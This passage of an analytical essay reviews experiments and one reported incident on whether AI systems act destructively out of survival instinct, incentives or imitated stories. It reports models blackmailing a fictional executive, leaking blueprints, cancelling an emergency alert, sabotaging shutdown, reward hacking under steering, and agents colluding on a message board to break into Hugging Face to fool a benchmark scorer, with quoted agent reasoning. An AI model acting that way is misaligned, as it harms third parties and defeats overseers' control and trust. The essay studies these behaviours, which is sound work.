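Agents that gave more weight to future points were also more aggressive, except where apples were very abundant. This fits the earlier calculation about long futures, in which patience made it worthwhile to remove a rival that was merely in the way.

Agents with larger networks also fired at rivals more often. Leibo and colleagues suggest this is because hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and a larger network can learn harder things. This would explain the result without assuming that intelligence makes agents violent.

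The study's other game, Wolfpack, supports this explanation. Two wolves chase a prey, and when one catches it, every wolf within a certain distance earns points, with more for each if both are there. Hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone because each wolf has to keep track of its partner. Here, larger networks made the agents cooperate more. Some wolves learned to find each other before they hunted, while others found the prey and waited for their partner. Greater ability helped the agents learn whichever profitable strategy was harder, so whether it made them more aggressive or more cooperative depended on the game.

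Gathering is good evidence that agents can learn to attack without anger, fear or a human example to copy, but much weaker evidence of how often machines would attack outside a game. The designers supplied the weapon, the only penalty for using it was a counter-attack, and the victim lost just a few apples. We learn even less about violence from Wolfpack, because a wolf that hunts alone doesn't hurt its partner.

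### Simulated nuclear crises

Language models have since played war games. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three more recent models play each other as leaders of rival nuclear powers. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

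On every turn, both leaders announced an action and then secretly chose the one they would actually take. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender through sanctions and conventional war to a nuclear attack on the enemy's cities. Payne gave each option a number on an escalation ladder, with a limited nuclear strike at 450 and all-out nuclear war at 1,000, but showed the models only the descriptions. The side that chose the higher-numbered option generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game.

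| Model | Games in which it reached 450 or higher | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |

The wins don't include games that models played against themselves. Payne reports that at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of games. That figure may be too high because it seems to count every choice from 450 upwards, and two of the higher rungs are only threats to attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times GPT-5.2 chose a lower rung, which a random accident built into the simulation raised to the top.

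No model chose any of the eight concessions, even when it was losing. The furthest the models backed down was to return their forces to where they had started, which accounted for 6.9% of choices.

Deadlines seemed to make GPT-5.2 escalate much further. In games without a deadline, it reached rung 450 only once in six games and lost every time it played another model. With a deadline, it reached rung 450 in all eight games. The median of its highest rung per game rose from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900. This makes strategic sense, because a player who is losing on the last turn has no later turns to consider.

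But the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. One included a warning that whichever side hesitated would face "total annihilation". In another, each leader read that the enemy planned to overthrow the government and that all options had to be considered. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the effect of a deadline from the effect of the scenario. The scoring also favoured escalation. The results therefore show that these models will use simulated nuclear weapons when the game rewards it and the instructions encourage it, but not that they would start a nuclear war if they had peaceful ways to succeed.

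Incentives can't explain everything the models did, though. In one crisis, which tested whether allies would stay loyal, Claude and Gemini escalated as far as threatening cities within 16 turns. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played the same crisis for 40 turns and never went beyond announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Payne suspects that training taught GPT-5.2 to avoid escalation unless the pressure became extreme.

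He suggests that the models may have been more willing to use nuclear weapons than human leaders because they lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. He also suggests that human restraint may be weaker than it looks, since it has been tested for only 80 years. The comparison is also imperfect because players in a simulation, unlike Kennedy, don't risk dying in a nuclear war, so a human player might be reckless too.

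### Sharing a lake

Agents can also do serious harm without attacking anyone, by using up something they all depend on. Piatti, Jin and colleagues tested this in *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024) with a simulation called GovSim. In one version, five agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they privately decide how much to catch, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining stock then doubles, up to 100 tons. If it falls below 5 tons, it never recovers.

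Five agents sharing a lake with 100 tons of fish can each take 10 tons a month forever, because the 50 tons left grow back to 100. If each takes 12 tons instead, 40 tons remain and grow to 80. The second month's catch leaves 20 tons, which grow to 40. A third catch of the same size would take 60 tons, so the agents empty the lake in the third month.

Fifteen language models played this game and two mathematically equivalent ones about sharing a pasture or a river. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full twelve months in 53% of runs, followed by Claude 3 Opus in 47% and GPT-4-turbo in 40%. Most of the models never did, and several ruined the resource in the first month.

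Bad arithmetic explains much of this overuse better than greed does. When Piatti and colleagues asked single agents to choose a sustainable catch, even the best models chose one at most 30% of the time, and models that did better on this test also made their resources last longer. Many of the agents did damage without considering the consequences.

Agents that could talk to each other usually agreed on a safe limit, and those that couldn't overused the resource by 22% more. A reminder inspired by the moral question "What if everybody does that?" made the resource last four months longer on average. But the reminder also told the agents how much they could take before the stock would shrink, so some of the improvement may have come from not having to calculate that limit themselves rather than from moral reflection.

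Cooperation was also easy to disrupt. When a newcomer told to maximise its own profit joined four cooperative GPT-4o agents, the share of runs that lasted all twelve months fell from 53% to 33%. In some runs, the others persuaded the newcomer to take less.

The evidence is mixed on whether better reasoning prevents these failures. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which agents that explicitly considered future consequences looked after a shared resource better than short-sighted ones. But *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025) reports that reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, become free-riders in public goods games. In these games, each player can pay into a fund that benefits everyone, and a free-rider takes the benefit without paying.

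The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the effect of greater ability depends on what the game rewards, as it did in Gathering and Wolfpack. An agent that thinks carefully will see that overfishing the lake soon leaves it with nothing, but it may also see that it can keep its money out of the fund and still benefit from everyone else's.

Later experiments have therefore changed the rules as well as the agents. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) cites studies of elected leaders, penalties and reputation. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) treats overuse as a failure of coordination, and checks whether the agents could still have kept the supply going, since it would be unfair to blame them for a collapse that nobody could have prevented.

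### Killing for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, built a simulation in which language model agents had to find energy to stay alive. An agent used 2 units of energy when it moved and 1 when it stayed still. It could give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. Nobody told the agents to survive. When energy was plentiful, they often shared it and had offspring.

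Masumori and Ikegami tested the effect of scarcity by placing two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no more to collect. GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. In one case, the attacker apologised to its neighbour before attacking. The other five models never attacked, and one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave energy away in 83% of trials, although this could make it die sooner.

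Masumori and Ikegami call this evidence of "genuine survival instincts", which they think models learn from human writing. Their own results give reason to doubt this, because GPT-4o's attack rate fell from 83% to 17% when they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", although the danger and the energy at stake were the same. They take the drop as a sign that the original attacks were serious, but it fits at least as well with the model continuing one kind of story when the text is about death and another when it is about a game.

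The sentence made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the paper contradicts itself about Gemini 2.5 Flash. Every rate is also a multiple of one sixth, which suggests only six trials per condition. If so, GPT-4o attacked in five trials without the sentence and one with it, and chance alone would produce a difference at least that large about 8% of the time.

The instructions may have encouraged violence as well. Masumori and Ikegami listed attacking and killing as a way to get energy, told the agents they would die without energy, and asked them to describe their feelings. They saw similar behaviour when they used milder words, such as "attack" without "kill", but they still gave every agent the option to attack and very few other ways to interact with a neighbour.

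In another test, the researchers ordered agents to collect treasure on the far side of a deadly poison zone. GPT-4o obeyed in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third when it had to cross the poison. A dead agent can't collect treasure, so an agent pursuing only its task, like the coffee robot, might also have refused. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had attacked its neighbour in half its trials, walked into the poison every time. An agent with a strong survival instinct should have avoided it.

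### Incentives or stories?

Experiments can separate the effects of incentives from those of stories by changing only one of them. Leibo and colleagues changed only the incentives, and their agents had no stories to act out, so the incentives must have caused the change in aggression. Masumori and Ikegami changed one sentence and kept the incentives the same, and GPT-4o seemed to behave differently. GovSim's lake, pasture and river follow the same mathematics, so they also allow this kind of comparison. The models did better with the lake, perhaps because they had to keep track of only fish, rather than both sheep and grass. Payne changed the deadlines and the stories together, so his results are harder to interpret.

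Language models therefore respond to both, and an experiment with a dramatic script can't show how aggressive they would be without the script. But a model that is aggressive because it is acting out a story can still hurt real people, for example by sending a threatening email.

Behavior also varies by model. Payne describes an earlier tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, covering nearly 32,000 decisions, in which Google's models exploited cooperative opponents while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when doing so ruined them. A result for one model is a poor guide to language models in general, let alone to machine minds of every possible kind.

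### Would people have done better?

None of the experiments described so far included human players, so they can't show whether machines are less destructive than people. The best evidence would come from having both play the same game.

*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared teams drawn from 214 national security experts with teams simulated by language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The human and simulated teams broadly agreed, but differed significantly in particular actions and in their strategic tendencies. Payne's summary is that the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. This is evidence against the idea that a mind without evolved drives will be calmer in a crisis, though it comes from one scenario and from models that are now old. The simulated team members also hardly argued with one another, which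 Lamparth and colleagues call "farcical harmony", so the models may have been poor imitations of a team in which somebody objects to a bad plan.

Artificial agents have behaved more kindly in other games. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (2026) lists fifteen studies that compare language models with people in strategic games. In one, GPT-3.5 was fairer than people in the dictator game, in which one player decides how to divide some money and the other has to accept the split. However, the human figures came from earlier research, not from people who played alongside the model.

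Figures borrowed from human experiments are common and can mislead. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026), for example, cites experiments in which people took 30–60% less from a shared resource once they could punish one another. If a model took more than those people did in a game with different rules, the rules might explain the difference.

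*Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* also points out that nobody has published a comparison between models and people in the contests economists use to study costly rivalry. In these games, each player spends money to improve its chance of winning a prize, and the losers don't get their money back. These contests would be a good place to look for a difference, because people who hate losing may spend more than the prize is worth, and an agent without pride might stop before reaching that point.

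## What motives lie behind the harm AI systems have done?

An experiment can show that an AI system attacks a rival without showing why. GPT-4o attacked its neighbour for energy much less often when told it was a player in a game, so its behaviour may have depended more on the story it was given than on the energy. Researchers face the same problem with more serious behaviour, such as AI systems blackmailing executives in simulations, sabotaging attempts to switch them off and, in July 2026, breaking into a real company's computers.

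LeCun and Zador expect machines to be peaceful partly because machines have no survival instinct, so it matters why these systems did harm. If the systems were trying to survive, something like that instinct has appeared without natural selection. If they had some other motive, the lack of a survival instinct offers less protection than it seemed to.

### Four possible motives

An AI system might resist shutdown because it wants to survive for its own sake, as an animal does, or only because it can't finish its task if it is shut down. It might be imitating the human characters in its training text, who mostly fight for their lives. Or it might be pursuing a score, such as a pass in a test, and do harm in the process. We would expect different behaviour depending on which explanation is right.

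| Motive | What we should see |
|---|---|
| A wish to survive | The system resists shutdown even when its work is finished or a successor will carry it on |
| Survival as a means | It resists while it has a task to finish, and then stops resisting |
| Imitation of human characters | Its behaviour changes when the story changes, even if the stakes stay the same |
| Pursuit of a score | It does harm that seems likely to improve its score, even when nothing threatens it |

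The motives can overlap, because imitation explains where a motive came from while the others explain what the behaviour is for. For example, a model imitating a frightened employee could act exactly as though it wanted to survive.

Sceptics think people read too much into such behaviour. In 2024 the historian Yuval Noah Harari told television audiences that GPT-4 had hired a human online to solve a puzzle websites use to keep out robots. When the worker asked if it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight. Quanta Magazine, citing transcripts of the experiment, calls Harari's version "wildly misleading" and argues that such stories reveal more about us than about language models. So for each case we should ask how much of the behaviour came from the people who set up the experiment.

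### Blackmail in a simulated office

Boudry explains Claude's blackmail of an executive as the continuation of a story about office intrigue. That case came from a larger set of experiments that Anthropic published in 2025 in *Agentic misalignment*. Anthropic gave 16 models from several developers the role of Alex, an agent that could read a fictional company's email and send messages without approval.

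In the main version, Alex had instructions to serve American interests, but the company had decided to take a more global approach. Alex learned from the emails that an executive named Kyle Johnson was about to replace it with a system that shared the company's new aims. It also learned that he was having an affair, but nobody told it to threaten him.

Anthropic then tested the possible motives separately. In a second version, Alex had no assigned goal and read in the emails that its replacement would have the same priorities and perform better. In a different scenario, an apparent rival company asked Alex for confidential military blueprints. The rival shared Alex's goal, which Alex's own company had abandoned, but the emails included a guarantee that nobody would shut Alex down or restrict it. Each figure below comes from 100 trials.

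| Model | Blackmail, with a goal conflict and a threat of replacement | Blackmail, with only a threat of replacement | Leaking blueprints, with only a goal conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 96% | 86% | 57% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96% | 73% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.6 | 87% | 63% | 100% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 80% | 51% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 | 80% | About 0% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79% | 66% | 73% |
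| Claude Sonnet 4 | 79% | 25% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | 15% | About 0% | 6% |
| Qwen3-235B | 9% | About 0% | 76% |

When Anthropic removed both the threat and the goal conflict, no model blackmailed anyone, and the only leak was by Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, in one of 100 trials.

GPT-4.1 behaved as though survival were only a means to its goal. It usually blackmailed Kyle when its replacement would abandon that goal, but almost never when the replacement had the same priorities. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 86% of trials even when its replacement had the same priorities, which looks much more like a wish to survive.

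The models' written reasoning makes even that doubtful. Some models suspected that the emails were wrong about the replacement's priorities, or distrusted Kyle because of the affair. Others wrote that self-preservation was critical, or invented a rule that allowed it. Anthropic suspects that the blackmail came from a combination of a desire to survive, bad reasoning and suspicion of the setup, but couldn't tell how much each contributed.

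The leaks are easier to interpret because Alex was safe whatever it did, and leaking the blueprints would not have given it more influence in the company. All 16 models still leaked them at least occasionally. Anthropic also gave Claude Opus 4 eight different goals, including several pairs of opposites, and it leaked blueprints with every one. So a goal was enough to produce the harm, but the leak rate depended heavily on the goal, ranging from 84% for promoting individual autonomy to 2% for letting ethical principles guide every decision.

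### How much did the experimenters put there?

The sceptical reading is strongest here. Anthropic repeatedly rewrote the scenario to make two Claude models more likely to misbehave, and it removed the ethical alternatives. Employees had already failed to change Kyle's mind, the chief executive was out of reach, and Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. In *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*, the blogger thezvi quotes a critic, Wyatt Walls, who reported a test suggesting that the self-preservation depended on one line of the instructions, which referred to Alex's ability to continue pursuing its goals. Walls was still worried, because many real instructions will be badly thought out.

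The 96% figure is therefore a very poor estimate of how often an AI office assistant would blackmail its boss. Anthropic knew of no such case in real use when it published the results. But closing off the alternatives explains only why the models considered blackmail, not why they chose it. Alex, like a person in the same position, could have accepted defeat and done nothing.

To test whether the models were knowingly playing along with a fiction, Anthropic asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in a test or in real use. Over 500 trials, it blackmailed Kyle in 55.1% of those in which it said the situation was real and 6.5% of those in which it said it was in a test. This counts against the idea that the model blackmailed him because it recognised the scenario as fiction. However, it doesn't show that believing the situation was real caused the blackmail. A model writing in character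 might both say the situation is real and write the threat that the plot seems to require.

Direct instructions helped only partly. Telling Claude Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, along with two similar rules, reduced blackmail from 96% to 37%. The same instructions prohibited disclosing confidential information, but they reduced leaks only from 96% to 75% in a version of the test that combined the goal conflict with a threat of replacement.

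Anthropic also built a scenario in which Kyle was trapped in a server room without enough oxygen and Alex could cancel the alert to the emergency services. Most of the ten models in the results cancelled it in more than half of their trials. Anthropic acknowledges that the situation is extremely contrived, but the instructions explained that cancelling a genuine alert could endanger people, so the models probably understood the danger. Anthropic left out models that cancelled the alert in more than 1% of trials when they had no reason to want Kyle dead.

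### Do models resist shutdown in order to survive?

Palisade Research, an organisation that studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems and interrupted them with a warning that asking for the next problem would shut down their computer. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* describes more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models. Some of them, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged the shutdown, although the task was simple and nobody had given them a reason to value their own existence.

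Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that models resisted shutdown because their instructions were unclear. The user had asked for answers to all the problems, and a model that allowed the shutdown couldn't submit them. They ran a similar experiment with Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing the instructions and the timing. They counted a model as complying only if it asked for the next problem immediately, so one that looked around before accepting shutdown counted as a failure.

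| What Gemini 2.5 Pro faced | Trials in which it complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown beforehand | 7% |
| An instruction to allow shutdown | 84% |
| An instruction that allowing shutdown mattered more than the task | 100% |
| The same instruction, and news that a newer model would replace it | 100% |
| The original instructions, but shutdown only after it had finished | 100% |

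The last row is the most revealing because the instructions had not become any clearer, but Gemini had nothing left to do. An agent that wanted to survive for its own sake would have as much reason to resist after finishing the problems as before. Gemini instead behaved as LeCun expected the coffee robot to.

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied in every trial once the instructions made the priority clear. Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran 1,000 trials in each condition with Gemini and 500 with OpenAI's models. Even 1,000 trials without a failure can't rule out a real failure rate of up to about 0.3%, since a model with that rate would still have about a 5% chance of never failing in 1,000 trials. Rajamanoharan and Nanda accept that resistance might return in a different setting, and that the models may have a mild preference for survival that this experiment couldn't detect.

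In *Shutdown resistance in reasoning models*, Palisade's strongest instruction was that allowing shutdown took priority over "literally any other instruction". Clearer instructions reduced resistance but did not end it. When Rajamanoharan and Nanda tried Palisade's wording in their experiment, it worked less well than their own. Palisade also found that models were less likely to obey the instruction when it appeared in the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's request. If small changes in wording can determine whether a model accepts shutdown, its resistance probably doesn't come from a strong wish to survive, but people also can't safely assume that it will allow shutdown.

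The evidence in this case supports the sceptical reading, at least against the claim that the model had a survival instinct. One of the researchers behind the original experiment agrees that the resistance came largely from something like a drive to complete the task. Rajamanoharan and Nanda add that Gemini's reasoning often included speculation that the situation was a trick or a puzzle. They regard the results as better evidence of accidents caused by unclear instructions than of a model pursuing its own agenda.

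That distinction matters less if an agent is running a hospital's computers. Instrumental convergence predicts that an agent will seek to survive as a means to its goal, and this motive doesn't have to last from one task to the next. An agent with no memory of yesterday can work out again today that it can't finish its job while switched off. Nanda replies that if a goal comes only from instructions, people can control the danger through those instructions, for example by saying that safety comes first. This is an advantage over an agent with a lasting wish to live, but it depends on somebody having thought of the right instruction beforehand.

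### Did human emotions arrive through text?

The blackmail experiments can't show whether a model's talk of desperation has anything to do with its decision. To find out, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes Claude, examined and altered the activity inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 (*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, 2026).

The researchers started with 171 words for emotions, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate". For each word, the model wrote 1,200 short stories about a character who felt that way. The researchers recorded the model's internal activity as it processed the stories, averaged it for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. This left a pattern characteristic of each emotion. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

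The patterns responded to meaning as well as to emotional words. When a user reported taking the painkiller Tylenol, changing only the dose from a safe amount to a dangerous one changed the patterns' activity.

Sofroniew and colleagues then tested whether the patterns affected behaviour by artificially strengthening them. The model chose between pairs of activities, and they used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, the kind used for chess players. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and strengthening the "hostile" pattern lowered it by 303. By the usual Elo formula, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, strengthening "blissful" for one of them would make the model choose it about 77% of the time, and strengthening "hostile" instead would reduce that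 to about 15%.

Using the same method, Sofroniew and colleagues found that the emotion patterns affect how often the model blackmails people, flatters them or reward hacks. In a programming task where the model could pass the tests without solving the problem, its rate of cheating reportedly rose from about 5% to about 70% as they strengthened the pattern for desperation. A podcast about the research, *What Happens Inside Claude When It Decides to Blackmail Someone* (2026), describes how the desperation pattern strengthened sharply as an early version of Sonnet 4.5 reasoned its way to blackmail. The model wrote, "it's blackmail or death. I choose blackmail." At least one model newer than those in Anthropic's 2025 experiments therefore still behaved this way during its development.

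This is the best evidence so far that a model can acquire something like a human drive from text. Like Marks and colleagues, Sofroniew and colleagues think that when the model plays the assistant, it draws on what it learned about people, because its training for that role can't cover every situation. Heylighen predicted that models would absorb human values from text, but this evidence suggests that they also absorb the states in which people abandon those values.

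Strengthening a pattern shows that it can change behaviour, but not how much of the model's ordinary behaviour it explains. The pattern for desperation also makes words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt" more likely, so it may partly represent high stakes or lack of time. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this shows the model feels anything. They also found no sign that the assistant has an emotional state that persists in its activity, as a person's mood does in the brain, though it can draw on emotions represented earlier in the text.

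Training on human text may teach a model about all our drives while giving only some of them much influence over what the assistant does. Models presumably represent hunger and tiredness, since people write about both, but assistants rarely behave as though they were hungry, while they often express enthusiasm or frustration.

Sceptics are right not to picture a frightened creature inside the computer, but wrong to dismiss the emotional language as mere style. If strengthening a pattern makes blackmail more common, the pattern matters to the victim whatever we call it.

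### The attack on Hugging Face

The harm in those experiments was simulated, but in July 2026 a very large number of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Outside investigators Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the agents' behaviour and reasoning in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

OpenAI was using a benchmark called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. In each task, an agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a flag. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs are impossible to attack in the intended way.

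OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, intending each to work alone. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Around 700 later joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of an internal research model, and nearly all the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents exceeded their permitted access on systems belonging to OpenAI, Hugging Face and a customer of another company.

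OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the agents obtained limited private data from Hugging Face. Nobody was hurt, and the incident did not affect OpenAI's customer data. The destruction was minor compared with human violence, but the agents attacked a real victim without a human directing them.

### What did the agents want?

The agents hoped to find clues at Hugging Face about how an automated scorer worked and how to fool it. They did not need the answers to their tasks, because within hours of setting up the board they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the paper about ExploitGym and believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained each flag and give no credit for cheating.

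The agents were wrong about the scorer. OpenAI's version didn't check how an agent had obtained its flag, so an agent could have passed by submitting the one it already had. OpenAI says the agents' efforts didn't improve their scores.

Wijk and colleagues asked an AI system to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
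|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The AI system judged that the main motive was understanding the scorer for about 60% of the agents, and finding solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. OpenAI puts more weight on solutions and calls looking them up a primary driver of the incident. The two accounts overlap, because earlier attempts could contain clues about both the scorer and the solutions, and OpenAI also says that thoughts about the scorer led many agents to continue. In both accounts the agents wanted to pass a test, and survival is not among the listed motives.

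These figures are less reliable than they look in the table. Wijk and colleagues spent only six days at OpenAI, over three visits, and had about 1,300 records of agents' work, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They couldn't read them all, so they relied heavily on copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, although other copies of that model had taken part in the attack. The copies doing the analysis made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reviewing, and the researchers couldn't rule out that some of them lied. The researchers also had no time to check the classification of motives carefully, couldn't run the internal model, and didn't investigate how its behaviour arose in training.

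An agent's written reasoning may also fail to reveal why it acts, but these agents' actions fit their reasoning. They spent days on projects for tampering with the scorer, and in the cases that Wijk and colleagues saw, they were interested in altering the records of their own work to deceive the scorer, not people. The tasks they discussed on the board also fit their reasoning. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), but these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed.

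Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) describes the incident as an extended form of reward hacking. OpenAI's analysis supports this, finding that complicated cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the internal model, and that the training then reinforced it. This resembles the invented example of the programming agent, in which rewarding success made rare cheating common.

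### Giving up a run for the group

Some agents risked their own tasks to help others. The group could learn some things about the scorer only if an agent risked crashing its own run or ruining its chance of passing. Recruiter agents looked for others that had nearly used up their computing budget and persuaded them to volunteer. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs while providing useful information.

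At first sight, this is hard to reconcile with a wish to survive. One agent had a very large budget left when another told it to end its run. It objected that it would lose its chance, then decided its chance was probably close to zero already and that "sacrifice" was "rational". A second agent promised to take part, tried to put it off for two hours, and gave in after another agent urged it to keep its promise.

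The sacrifices were smaller than they sound. Many volunteers thought they had little to lose because they believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing a flag they hadn't earned. Other copies of the same model would also keep running, so by Bostrom's reasoning the end of one run might have mattered little. Some agents did put their own task first. The agent that first suggested one type of experiment removed its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because the risk of failing outweighed what the group would learn.

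Even so, Wijk and colleagues found many agents sharing discoveries that brought them no clear benefit, and little sign of free-riding. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained agents to cooperate in certain cases, which might have carried over to a situation where nobody wanted them to. The agents may also have been imitating human writing, which is full of comrades who sacrifice themselves for a cause. One agent, deciding whether to give up its remaining budget, noted that its "gut" was against it but that fairness favoured going ahead.

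Fortune (2026) reported on University of California research in which models acted to preserve other models, and did so more often when they knew that other models were present. The researchers suggested that the models might be copying how people protect their loved ones, and sometimes strangers, or might have a general reluctance to harm other agents. Loyalty of this kind made the agents at Hugging Face more dangerous, because by cooperating they achieved things that Wijk and colleagues doubt one agent could have managed alone, however long it ran.

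### The agents that refused

Not every agent took part. One saw what the others were doing, called it malicious and decided to keep away. OpenAI quotes another as writing "clearly unethical. We won't." Some agents acted to stop others from transferring private data.

Others objected only to particular methods. One agent asked the board whether it could email the owner of a dataset to request access, and another vetoed this as manipulation of a real person. The first agent accepted the veto, but neither seems to have thought that the same principle ruled out the attack.

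Of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, over 90% quickly joined it. Many of them recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some asked themselves whether it was ethical, but this seldom changed what they did. One agent admitted that the attack was outside its task but reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Another hesitated to do unauthorised harm until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which it treated as permission. Wijk and colleagues found three to six agents that considered alerting people, but none that did.

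These are familiar human excuses, and we would expect them if the model had learned from human text how groups justify themselves. But the evidence doesn't let us separate that influence from the effects of its training in teamwork and hard tasks. The agents' situation didn't determine their behaviour, since a few copies of the same models read the same board and refused.

The sceptical reading is much harder to apply to this case than to the simulated office. The impossible tasks did rule out honest success, much as Anthropic closed off Alex's alternatives, and OpenAI had removed several safeguards for the tests. OpenAI later found that its usual software and instructions could reduce the models' tendency to break into systems in ExploitGym tests more than a hundredfold. But nobody had written a story about a swarm of agents attacking another company. A sceptic can fairly object to calling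 the agents rebels, since most of them were trying to pass the test people had given them, but Hugging Face would have needed to repair its systems whatever the agents were called.

### Does danger require a survival instinct?

The evidence is fairly consistent with the claim that AI has no survival instinct. Gemini accepted shutdown once its work was done, and some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ended their own runs. The best evidence for a wish to survive is Claude Opus 4's blackmail of a man who was replacing it with a similar system, but that could also have come from imitation or bad reasoning.

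AI agents have also done harm when their own survival wasn't at stake. Every model in Anthropic's experiment leaked blueprints at least once despite a guarantee that nobody would shut it down, and hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face for a test score. A survival instinct may therefore cause destructive behaviour, but it isn't necessary for it.

Nothing in these cases seems to suggest that the agents wanted to rule anyone, and LeCun and Zador could reply that their claim was about domination. But two thirds of the agents in the sample wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, and OpenAI says some stopped thinking about their own tasks and began collecting whatever access might help the group. These agents were seeking power as a means to an end, although on a far smaller scale than a takeover of humanity.

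A modest aim didn't limit the harm either. The agents' goal was only to pass, and they already had answers that would have passed. They carried on because they weren't certain the scorer would accept those answers, rather like Bostrom's agent that keeps counting its 32 paperclips.

The agents in the attack were mostly trying to earn a score, so changing what earns one is more useful than removing a wish to survive or making shutdown less frightening. OpenAI says it is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. An agent that could have passed by reporting that its task was impossible would have had much less reason to look for help at Hugging Face. This works only if developers can tell an honest report from a lazy one, since an agent can also learn to call every difficult task impossible.

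## Which restraints on violence would be lost along with biology?

Along with the survival instinct, natural selection gave people care for others, guilt and a dislike of hurting anyone. These feelings hold back the drives behind fights over food, mates and status. A mind that never evolved might lack the restraints as well as the drives, and could then be more destructive than a biological one.

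### How care and guilt evolved

A newborn mammal dies unless its mother feeds it, so mothers who responded to crying left more descendants than mothers who ignored it. In 1964 the biologist William Hamilton worked out when selection favours helping a relative:

*r* × *b* > *c*

Here *r* is how closely the two are related (one half for full sisters), *b* is the number of extra offspring the relative has because of the help, and *c* is the number the helper gives up. A woman who has one fewer child so that her sister can raise three more meets the condition, because 0.5 × 3 is more than 1.

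Relatedness (*r*) between strangers is close to zero, so it does not explain kindness to strangers. Robert Trivers argued in 1971 that unrelated animals can gain by trading favours. He suggested that guilt evolved because it pushes a cheat to make amends before the partner stops cooperating.

On both accounts, care is selective. Soldiers who would die for one another can still burn down a village.

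### Do people dislike the harm or the act?

People may hold back from violence because they imagine the victim's pain. They may also recoil from the act itself, much as someone might hesitate to eat sugar from a jar labelled "poison". Cushman, Gray and colleagues (2012), in *Simulating Murder*, tried to separate these two reactions by having people commit pretend violence.

They recruited 108 volunteers and divided them into three groups. One group attacked a research assistant in ways that could not hurt him, such as hitting a false shin with a hammer and firing a replica gun in his face. This group also smacked a realistic baby doll against a table. Another group watched somebody else do these things. The last group made similar but innocent movements, such as hammering an imaginary nail or sawing at a cardboard loaf with a rubber knife. The experimenter stressed that everything was pretend.

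The researchers measured *total peripheral resistance*, which rises when blood vessels narrow, as they do under unpleasant stress. This resistance equals average blood pressure divided by the heart's output, multiplied by 80. The table gives the average change from each person's resting level.

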